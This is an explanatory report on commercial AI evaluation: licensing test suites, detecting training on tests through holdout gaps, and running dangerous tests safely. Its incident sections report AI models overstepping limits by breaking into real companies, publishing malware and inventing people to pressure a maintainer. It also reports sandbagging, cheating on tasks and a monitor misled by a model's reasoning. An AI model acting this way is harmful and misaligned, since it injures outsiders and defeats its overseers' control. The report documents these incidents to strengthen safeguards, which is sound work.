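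Reputation checks can also be unfair to legitimate users. Carter and Butchello warn that these checks tend to favour established, wealthy institutions over newer ones and those in poorer countries. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not an automated check, to judge each application.

The people who judge applications should not earn commission on the sale. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a way to separate reviewing from selling. Microsoft had sensitive data and code from a study of whether AI-designed sequences could evade DNA suppliers' safety checks. It had a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, manage access to them. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.

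A small evaluator may struggle to pay for all this. Organisations in the NTI case studies complained of legal fees and staff time, and several wanted standard licence templates, which don't exist yet for biological AI tools. Evaluators could share the cost of writing a template. For tools at the two highest levels, Carter and Butchello recommend that the licence forbid any further sharing. They also suggest asking users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it. Evaluators could adopt both measures.

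### SecureBio's integrity rules

SecureBio forbids customers to train on any part of its evaluations. It also aims for procedures that prevent harmful misuse even if a customer breaks the contract. This is sensible because a company that secretly trains on a test is unlikely to disclose it.

Much of the protection comes from what SecureBio withholds. In its hosted tests, it keeps solutions private and reports only overall scores. It also maintains holdout sets and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on the other items. It places *canary strings*, or unique markers, in its evaluations and searches for publicly leaked tasks. If the protections against harmful use seem inadequate, SecureBio can change or decline the evaluation.

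Canary strings work well against accidental leaks into training data. A developer can search its training data for the marker and delete any file that contains it. If a model can recite the marker, it has almost certainly seen such a file. But the marker doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it. An evaluator could also put a different marker in each customer's copy, which would often show whose copy had leaked.

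Even if the evaluator reports only overall scores, a developer that can order unlimited hosted runs could check whether a particular answer is right by submitting a model that answers one question and refuses the rest. The evaluator can make this much harder by limiting the number of runs and rounding the scores. Overall scores also don't show honest developers which subjects need better safeguards, which they want to know. Reporting a separate score for each subject, based on at least 20 questions, would be a reasonable compromise.

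SecureBio's rule on solutions covers only the private tests it runs itself. A customer that runs a licensed suite in-house needs the answer key, unless it sends the model's answers back for scoring. If the customer has the key, the ban on training depends mostly on the customer's honesty and the holdout set.

A licence that bans only training on the test is also too narrow. A developer could obey it and still write practice questions modelled on the test, or keep whichever training method gives the best score. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer could teach the model to fail the questions it recognises. The clause on permitted use should rule out all of these.

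### The FrontierMath contract

The FrontierMath contract is the best-documented example of one that left too much unspecified. OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as a funder. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and many didn't know who was paying. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. Around the same time, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, but Epoch AI did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. That became public only after the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*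 drew attention to the arrangement.

In reply to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI added in its own statement that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, but not systematically. So the contract explains why the mathematicians weren't told OpenAI's name, but Epoch AI could still have told all of them that an AI company was involved, and many never heard this.

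Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. One reader urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. A contributor doubted this would help, since nobody could easily check whether OpenAI complied. Another reader answered that breaking a written promise would be a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. That added risk is a good reason to insist on a written ban, even if it is hard to enforce.

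Other readers worried more about uses other than training. Because OpenAI had the problems, it could test many small experimental models on them and keep the methods that raised the score. OpenAI staff have denied using the problems to guide o3's development, and had described the test as "strongly held out". But the public couldn't verify this because the holdout set wasn't ready. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said the team was still developing it. The final plan was to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but not their solutions.

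A better contract would have included at least these terms:

- Epoch AI may name its funder and describe the funder's access to the data before any mathematician agrees to contribute.
- OpenAI may not train on the problems, write practice problems based on them, or use the scores to choose between training methods.
- Epoch AI picks the holdout set at random before it delivers anything, and OpenAI receives neither the problems nor the solutions in it.
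- Until Epoch AI has tested a model on the holdout set, anyone who publishes a score for that model describes it as unchecked.

OpenAI might not have signed such a contract. One reader offered to bet at even odds that it would refuse to put even the ban on training in writing. The wider ban would also make a difficult test less valuable to a developer. But Epoch AI would have learned before the work began whether its customer wanted an independent measurement or a tool for building better models.

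Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It has since sold a product on quite different terms, a *FrontierMath* collection of open problems. The questions are public, and as far as Epoch AI knew at release, nobody had solved them, so there was no answer key to leak. Customers pay for access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI promises to grant this access uniformly and never exclusively. A customer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Evaluators shouldn't copy this design for dangerous biology, where a new answer could itself cause serious harm.

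### Checking scores against a holdout set

Suppose a customer's model scores 62% on 300 licensed items and 48% on 100 holdout items. If the items are independent of one another, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 300 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. The gap of 14 points is about 2.4 times as large, which statisticians write as *z* ≈ 2.4. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.5% of the time.

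The result is good evidence that the gap isn't luck, but it doesn't prove that the customer trained on the test. The holdout items may be harder. The licensed items may have leaked from another customer and reached the model through the open web. The developer may have kept the version that happened to score best. An evaluator that checks 20 honest models a year has about a 25% chance of seeing at least one gap this large.

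The evaluator can reduce the first problem by choosing the holdout items at random. It should also test models from developers that never had access to the files. If those models average 57% on the licensed items and 45% on the holdout items, the holdout set is about 12 points harder, and only 2 points of the customer's gap remain unexplained. If they average 55% and 54%, the holdout set is only about 1 point harder, and 13 points remain for the customer to explain.

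A small gap also doesn't prove that a customer avoided training on the licensed items. If training on them raised the score by 8 points, a check of this size would detect it less than a third of the time. With a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator should also look for a gap in the other direction, because a model that has learned to fail the licensed questions would do better on the holdout set.

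Epoch AI has run this kind of check on OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. With 237 problems in the first group and 53 in the second, *z* is only about 1.3. In the hardest tier, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held out. The formula gives a *z* of about 2.2 here, but it is unreliable with so few problems. Under an exact test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is about 7%, which agrees with Epoch AI's judgement that neither difference is statistically significant.

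GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern in the hardest tier, where it solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is true, but both models did much better on the held-out problems, so these may be easier for AI. If so, that could hide a moderate advantage on the shared problems. Scores from other developers' models on both groups would help settle this.

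The licence should set how large a gap is acceptable. ARC Prize does this for the open-source entries it verifies. It accepts a new score only if the results on its public and semi-private tasks differ by no more than 3, 10 or 15 points, depending on the benchmark version. Under a licence, a larger gap should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic penalty. The customer could have two weeks to search its training data for test items while the evaluator writes and runs fresh questions. In the meantime, anyone who publishes the higher score should have to publish the lower one next to it.

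### Copies, staff and publication

FrontierMath's contributors were told not to discuss the problems by email or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online tools for writing and programming. A developer's employees need rules at least as strict, because they have most of the collection rather than a few problems. The licence should name the people who may open the files and exclude anyone who prepares training data.

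When the licence ends, a senior employee can certify that the developer has deleted its copies, but the evaluator can't easily verify this. It is safer to assume that every delivered copy is permanent and to replace the items regularly.

A publication deadline is as important as the right to publish. SecureBio lets developers read its public reports in advance to mark confidential business information. Without a time limit, a developer could use such a review to block publication. ARC Prize publishes results no later than 30 days after a model's public release, or 30 days after the test if the model is already public, and no sponsor can delay this.

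Under a delivered licence, the developer produces the score and may also publish it. If it does, the licence should require it to state which version of the suite and which harness it used, how many items it ran, and whether the evaluator has checked the result. ARC Prize lets companies display its badge only next to scores it has verified.

### Faults that come to light later

Most incident clauses cover only problems in the customer's own test. But in the summer of 2026, several of Irregular's customers disclosed incidents that turned out to have the same cause, a fault in one of Irregular's scenarios. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes three additions to evaluation contracts.

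The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network access, the targets, and the model's safeguards. If it later found a serious fault in anything a customer's runs had used, it would have to tell that customer, even if it found the fault during another company's test. The customer could also ask the evaluator to check its old runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

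These terms require little extra work from an evaluator that keeps good records from the start. Without those records, it may have to reconstruct old tests after the logs have expired and settings have changed. The duty covers only serious faults in systems that the customer actually used, which limits the risk of refund demands.

The duty should also cover scoring errors, which the proposal doesn't specifically mention. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two FrontierMath problems and corrected the scores of five models or settings. In a biology suite, a similar correction could raise a model's score above a safety threshold after its release. The developer and any regulator that had relied on the score would need to know at once.

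This clause can conflict with the one on deletion, because transcripts of successful runs may be too dangerous to keep for years. The evaluator can keep each run's settings and item scores for as long as the model is in use, and delete the dangerous text earlier. It could not rescore some answers after that, so it should have a second expert check the results closest to a threshold before it deletes the text.

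The customer should have to report leaks just as promptly. If it finds test items in its training data, it should tell the evaluator before publishing a score, even if they got there by accident.

### Liability

A customer that pays $200,000 a year will probably try to limit its liability to one year's fees, which may not pay for a new suite. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to build, so the cap would cover at most half of that cost. The evaluator would also have to prove which customer leaked the files, which is another reason to mark each copy differently.

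If a faulty test environment lets a model attack a real company, the victim's losses could exceed everything a small evaluator owns. Buyers should therefore ask evaluators for proof of insurance. Neither insurance nor a high liability cap would be of much use if a leak helped someone start an epidemic, so the evaluator also needs the right to suspend a customer's access as soon as it has good reason to suspect a breach.

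An evaluator can impose some penalties without going to court. ARC Prize can remove a company's results, announce the removal publicly, and bar the company from future tests. A large developer may fear these penalties more than a bill for $200,000. But an evaluator with four customers will hesitate to ban one of them. ARC Prize's board consults a panel of outside academics before it acts. A commercial evaluator should go further and let such a panel decide.

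## Storing the suite and running it safely

An evaluator can ban a customer who leaks test items, but it can't get the items back, so it also needs technical controls. These must protect the hazardous content in its questions, answers and transcripts; the developer's unreleased model; and outsiders whom the model might harm during a test. Each needs different protection, since encryption keeps a thief from reading an answer key but won't stop a model with internet access from attacking a stranger's website.

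### Practical controls

| What needs protection | How it goes wrong | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Theft, a careless copy, or a transcript in the wrong database | Separate storage for each class, few readers, a record of every access |
| Unreleased model | Someone steals an access key or reads confidential output | Keys that expire quickly, spending alerts, separate storage for each developer |
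| Outsiders | The model reaches real systems during a test | No internet by default, stated limits, live monitoring with an automatic stop |

The fictional evaluator with 40 Sealed items could keep them encrypted on machines that connect only to the model under test, and decrypt each item only when a run uses it. A second person should approve any copy that leaves those machines. Staff who maintain the website or handle sales don't need access, and the biologists who wrote the questions each need only their own drafts.

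In August 2026 Google and several partners tried a way to keep the questions in a hosted test secret from the developer without relying on its promise not to store them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. The tests ran in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted prompts and weights went in, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Only AVERI, a research institute and one of the evaluators, could decrypt and grade the answers in its run.

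This protects a dangerous question much better than a contract that forbids logging. But the pilot used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and written prompts. A long agent task would also need its tools and simulated network inside the enclave. Hiding the prompts also means the developer can no longer notice if an evaluator's employee asks the model for something the test doesn't need.

Evaluators usually reach an unreleased model through an *API key*, a password that lets their software send it requests. A key to a model without safeguards is worth stealing, so it should work only from the evaluator's own machines and expire within days. It should also be kept out of the test environment, because the model could read it there.

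Transcripts need the most care because a single file can contain a dangerous answer, a developer's confidential information and, after an accident, a third party's passwords. Software should save each transcript straight to the store for its class and label it with the developer's name. Most researchers can then work from scores and redacted copies. The evaluator can keep the network logs for years after deleting the dangerous text. These logs list which addresses a machine contacted and when, so they take up little space, reveal almost no biology and let the evaluator recheck old tests.

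### METR's two security incidents

METR had two security incidents in the spring of 2026 and published a frank account of them. It sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive (METR, 2026). The first is published material, and the second is unpublished results about public models and the keys to those models. The third covers output from private models and keys to models without safeguards. The fourth covers developers' secrets, such as training methods and release dates. METR keeps the third and fourth categories behind information barriers so that most of its staff can work freely without seeing them.

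In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the researcher's largely AI-written app silently disabled the login. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal an API key for public models and used the key for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR took so long to notice partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages from tests of unreleased models. Its credits were also free, so spending had no natural limit and there was no large bill to alert anyone. Evaluators that receive free access should still set a budget and an alarm that goes off when they exceed it.

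In May attackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. METR thinks they wanted money and perhaps access to unreleased models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have contained only material on public models, but some output from sensitive models had ended up there. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read private data.

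METR had a sensible classification scheme, but some files ended up in the wrong place. An evaluator can reduce that risk by having software check a file's label before saving it, and by regularly searching its least protected databases for the names of unreleased models. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, tightened its rules on personal devices, and hired a security lead. It also reviews any app that researchers want to make public.

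### How models reached real companies from Irregular's tests

METR was dealing with attackers from outside, whereas the models Irregular tested attacked outsiders. Irregular was running *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database.

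Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm's engineers invented the company's name. They usually check such names against real businesses and websites, but they missed a little-known website with a matching address. The model's instructions included the invented name and the internal addresses where it should look for the simulated target. The test environment also had a working internet connection, which Irregular says was unintentional.

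Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six runs, all of them in Irregular's environments:

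- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional company's name. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
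- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had not specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so evaluators can't count on victims to alert them.

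The search missed some transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, and found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious.

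In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it thought the models had also explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

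Three other developers had incidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw, read information and changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies, guessing passwords in one case and using publicly available credentials it had found in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company.

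Anthropic writes that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, so the single scenario to which Irregular traces the problem can't explain everything. The matching name explains why several models attacked one particular website. The open connection was a wider fault, and no model could have attacked anybody outside without it.

### The order of disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
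|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies |
| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 changes a real website's database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate break-in at Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
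| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| August | Irregular publishes its account |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, and Google confirms its own on the 18th |

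Irregular writes that it waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. Google did not comment until September, although an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that all relevant labs had heard about the problem in late July. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, and answered that its investigation was still going on.

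Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said that disclosure wasn't warranted because the model had done no damage and stopped by itself, and compared the event to a bug bounty. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws and rewards them for finding any. Google also told the three companies and the federal authorities.

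Irregular had some good reasons to wait. Details of an unreleased model are confidential, and victims need time to fix their systems before the flaws become public. Even saying that one more customer was affected might have pointed to Google, the only one of Irregular's four best-known customers that the press hadn't yet linked to the fault. But an evaluator that depends on a few large customers also has a commercial reason to let them speak first. If the contract sets a deadline for disclosing harm to outsiders, neither side has to negotiate one during a crisis.

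### What commercial pressure contributed

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes. He also said that Irregular fixed the error the same day, which suggests that checking for it would have been quick. But tight deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because the incidents run from January to July. Over those roughly six months, Irregular and its customers could have used the time between deadlines to check the connection.

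Irregular also used the scenario with the matching name for several customers. This spreads the cost of building a complicated simulation, but it exposes every customer to any fault in it. Sharing also has a safety advantage, because a fault that one customer finds can be fixed for everyone. Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, though the warning would have been more useful in January.

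The division of responsibility was unclear. Anthropic wrote the prompt that ruled out internet access, but the environment Irregular built had it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the labs hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

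A US senator still held Meta answerable, questioning the company's own containment and monitoring and how it authorises tests with weaker safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). This is reasonable, because a developer that hands over a model without its usual safeguards should find out where the model will run. Before each test, one named person should try to reach the internet from inside the environment and record the result. If the evaluator does this, the developer can repeat the check on a sample of tests.

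Irregular says in its defence that the incidents were rare and hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools are of limited use because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. That does make transcripts hard to review, but a sealed test needs only a simple alarm that goes off whenever a machine contacts a public address. Irregular also argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Those tests do need more sophisticated monitoring, but Irregular itself says the access in these cases was unintentional.

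Irregular also plays down what the incidents reveal about the models, since the website it discusses had poor security and most leading models could have broken into it. Martin points out that its spokesperson's denial of any "sophisticated cyber action" fits badly with Anthropic's account of the malicious package. A model can do a lot of damage with simple techniques if it doesn't give up. Mythos 5 used basic techniques but kept going through a long series of obstacles, and even tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account.

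### A government evaluator had an incident too

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't depend on fees from developers, also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

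The institute had deliberately provided this internet connection so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also hadn't told the models to leave real people and services alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but its general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within about an hour.

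Persistent models, vague limits, impossible tasks and a lack of live monitoring can therefore cause problems even without commercial pressure, and changing how evaluators are paid would not fix those problems. The institute did have an advantage in disclosure because it didn't have to wait for several paying customers, and it published about a week after discovering the incident.

ComplexDiscovery (2026) warns against treating that summer's incidents as the same failure, because their causes differed. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face. Models from Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection that somebody had left open. A model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had too long a list of permitted sites. Checking the connection would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents, which happened at Irregular, but OpenAI needed a stronger test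 environment and Moonshot AI needed a shorter list.

### How likely is an intrusion?

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried this risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one intrusion in 5,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^5,000 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. With four tests of that size, it would rise to about 57%. Irregular's point that the incidents were rare is therefore not very reassuring for a company that runs thousands of simulations per test.

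But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six attacked the same company because of one unlucky name. If those four count as a single event, there were three events in 141,006 runs, and the chance for 5,000 runs falls to about 10%.

Even this figure is an average over scenarios with very different risks. Suppose all the danger came from 600 runs of faulty scenarios, with a 1% chance of an intrusion in each run, and the other runs were safe. A customer who ran a faulty scenario 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one intrusion, while a customer who did 5,000 runs of sound scenarios would face no risk. An evaluator can't tell from the average which customer it resembles, so it has to inspect each scenario.

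The UK test shows that the rate depends on the set-up and the model. About 8% of all its runs went wrong, compared with about a fifth of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

### What developers now require

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

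- Isolation: tests run without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model, the access keys stay outside it, and the evaluator verifies all this before every evaluation. Anthropic discusses exceptions case by case.
- Trial escapes: under close supervision, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the environment before the real test begins.
- Solvable tasks: the evaluator confirms that the model can complete the task within the rules.
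- Clear limits: every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is none.
- Live monitoring: a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These rules address most of the known causes at Irregular and the UK institute. The rule on wording is especially useful because an instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open. Telling the model there is no internet when there is gives it a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

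When Anthropic tried new monitoring tools on the old transcripts, its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as a simulation based on that reasoning. At least one alarm should therefore depend only on network traffic, so that the model's reasoning can't mislead it.

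Evaluators can't rely on better-behaved models either. In a simulated test that Anthropic built with no solution inside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside the simulation, but 30% is far too high for an evaluator to leave an internet connection open.

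These checks take time. Anthropic wants partners to test for escapes "at length" before an evaluation, which will be hard to fit into a 48-hour job. The developer should pay for the checks separately and agree that the evaluation period starts only after the environment has passed them. Otherwise the evaluator who checks least can offer the fastest and cheapest service.

Other developers have published less detail. In August OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, handles requests for internet access, and sets rules for monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Google says it worked with Irregular on changes to Irregular's testing. Irregular promised more manual review, clearer documentation for each scenario, and repeated checks of fictional names, because people keep registering new websites. It also promised a white paper on good practice, which had no publication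 date in early November.

An evaluator can make sure a web address in a scenario doesn't belong to someone else by buying it first. Another option is an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so nobody can register it, but that ending reveals to the model that it is in a test.

Rules that cover only cybersecurity tests are too narrow. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 involving the evaluation company Trajectory Labs. During a test for misaligned behaviour, AI agents probed Epoch AI's live website and impersonated staff. They got no private data.

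Biology tests can carry the same risk. A test like ABC-Bench's task on DNA suppliers' safety checks could use a simulated supplier with a real company's name. If somebody also left the internet connection open, the model might send that company a real order. Evaluators should run such tasks in a sealed environment and give the model no means of payment.

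## Deciding what to publish about methods and results

After a test, the developer, governments and the public all want to know how it went, but they need different details. An evaluator that publishes too much can reveal dangerous biological information or spoil the test for later models. But readers need enough detail to interpret the score, and withholding it makes bad results easier to hide.

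### Four reasons to withhold

An evaluator may protect its own material because publishing it could be dangerous, contaminate the evaluation or reduce licence income. Testing an unreleased model adds a fourth reason, because the evaluator has usually seen information that belongs to the developer. People who can judge a biological hazard are rarely the right people to judge a trade secret, so each reason needs its own criteria and reviewer.

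| Reason | Test | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public danger | Would the passage make serious harm easier for someone who can already read everything public? | Biosecurity experts with no role in sales, at least one of them from outside |
| Contamination | Could a model that trained on the passage score higher without becoming more able? | The evaluator's measurement staff |
| The evaluator's trade secrets | Could a competitor use the passage to copy the suite, and can readers judge the result without it? | The evaluator, with an outside reviewer who can object publicly |
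| The developer's confidential information | Would the developer want the same redaction if the result were flattering? | The developer proposes, the evaluator decides, and a neutral person settles disputes |

The criterion for confidential information is hard to apply once everyone knows the evaluation score, so the evaluator and the developer should agree before testing on what counts as confidential, such as release dates and training methods. If the developer later wants to remove anything else, it should have to give a written reason.

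Some reasons for redaction also expire. Contamination stops mattering when the evaluator retires a question, and a release date is no longer secret after the release. The evaluator should label each redaction with every reason for it and, where possible, an end date. For example, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards is dangerous, and it may also be part of the evaluator's know-how. Once the developer has fixed the safeguard, only the commercial reason may be left, and someone should check whether it justifies the redaction.

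ISED's guide lists sensitive datasets, methods of attack and contamination as reasons to withhold material, but no commercial reason. A company that depends on licence income can't rule out commercial reasons entirely. It can still accept that protecting a trade secret is the weakest of the four reasons, since publishing one would hurt only the evaluator.

### What can nearly always be published

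ISED argues for openness because nobody can trust a result, compare it with another or base a decision on it without knowing how the evaluator got it, and because other researchers can find flaws only in a method they can see. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

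Most of what readers need describes the procedure and contains no hazardous biology. An evaluator can nearly always publish:

- the claim it tested and the kind of task, such as working out why experiments fail
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and the access the evaluator had
- the number of attempts and the budget for each
- the scoring method and the human baseline, including who the experts were
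- the checks for misleading results
- who paid, and who could review or edit the draft

Evaluators usually have to withhold answer keys, holdout items, a model's dangerous answers, exact ways round safeguards and a developer's training methods, but they can still describe much of this material. ISED suggests explaining how the evaluator built and validated a secret dataset, and perhaps adding invented examples that show what the questions look like.

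According to ISED, holding back a few items does little to prevent contamination, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training data. This is a good reason to keep most of a test private while it is in use, but not to keep harmless questions private after the evaluator has retired them.

### Two checklists for reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most detailed of these reporting standards for biology. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological question sets and tasks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

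| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | How the builders made and checked the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active, and whether the testers tried to get round them |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
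| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how the testers recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong |

Some criteria apply only to human graders, some only to AI graders and some only to tests without a human baseline, so a test with an AI grader and a human baseline would have to meet 23 of the 28. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For example, it gets half a point for showing one test question with a sample answer, and the full point if it also explains whether the question is typical.

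The developer may black out the dangerous parts of that question. In the standard's invented example, readers can still see how many steps are missing from the answer, roughly how long they were, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test, so they get some idea of how hard the test is.

Everything must appear in one document, so a developer that uses the Virology Capabilities Test has to repeat the virologists' scores in its own report, even if they are published elsewhere. A developer can withhold a detail that is too sensitive to publish without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body provides a statement about it for the report.

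STREAM grades only the reporting. A report on a badly designed test could earn full marks if it gave readers enough information to spot the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 has a shorter list of what reports should cover, aimed mostly at tests in which a model works through many steps: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for misleading results. The claim comes first because it determines the right set-up. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator gives them the same tasks and budget, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To measure one model's best performance, the evaluator uses the strongest harness that a capable user could reasonably build. A fair comparison can therefore understate what both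 models can do.

OpenAI names five things that can distort a score: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks, and *sandbagging*, where a model does badly on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by making it seem that a high score might lead to unlearning or block the model's release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Publishing only the scores would have made the result look like stronger evidence against sandbagging than it was.

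METR (2026) had a similar problem when estimating the length of software tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. Readers need to know how METR handled the cheating to interpret the estimate, and METR can explain this without revealing any tasks.

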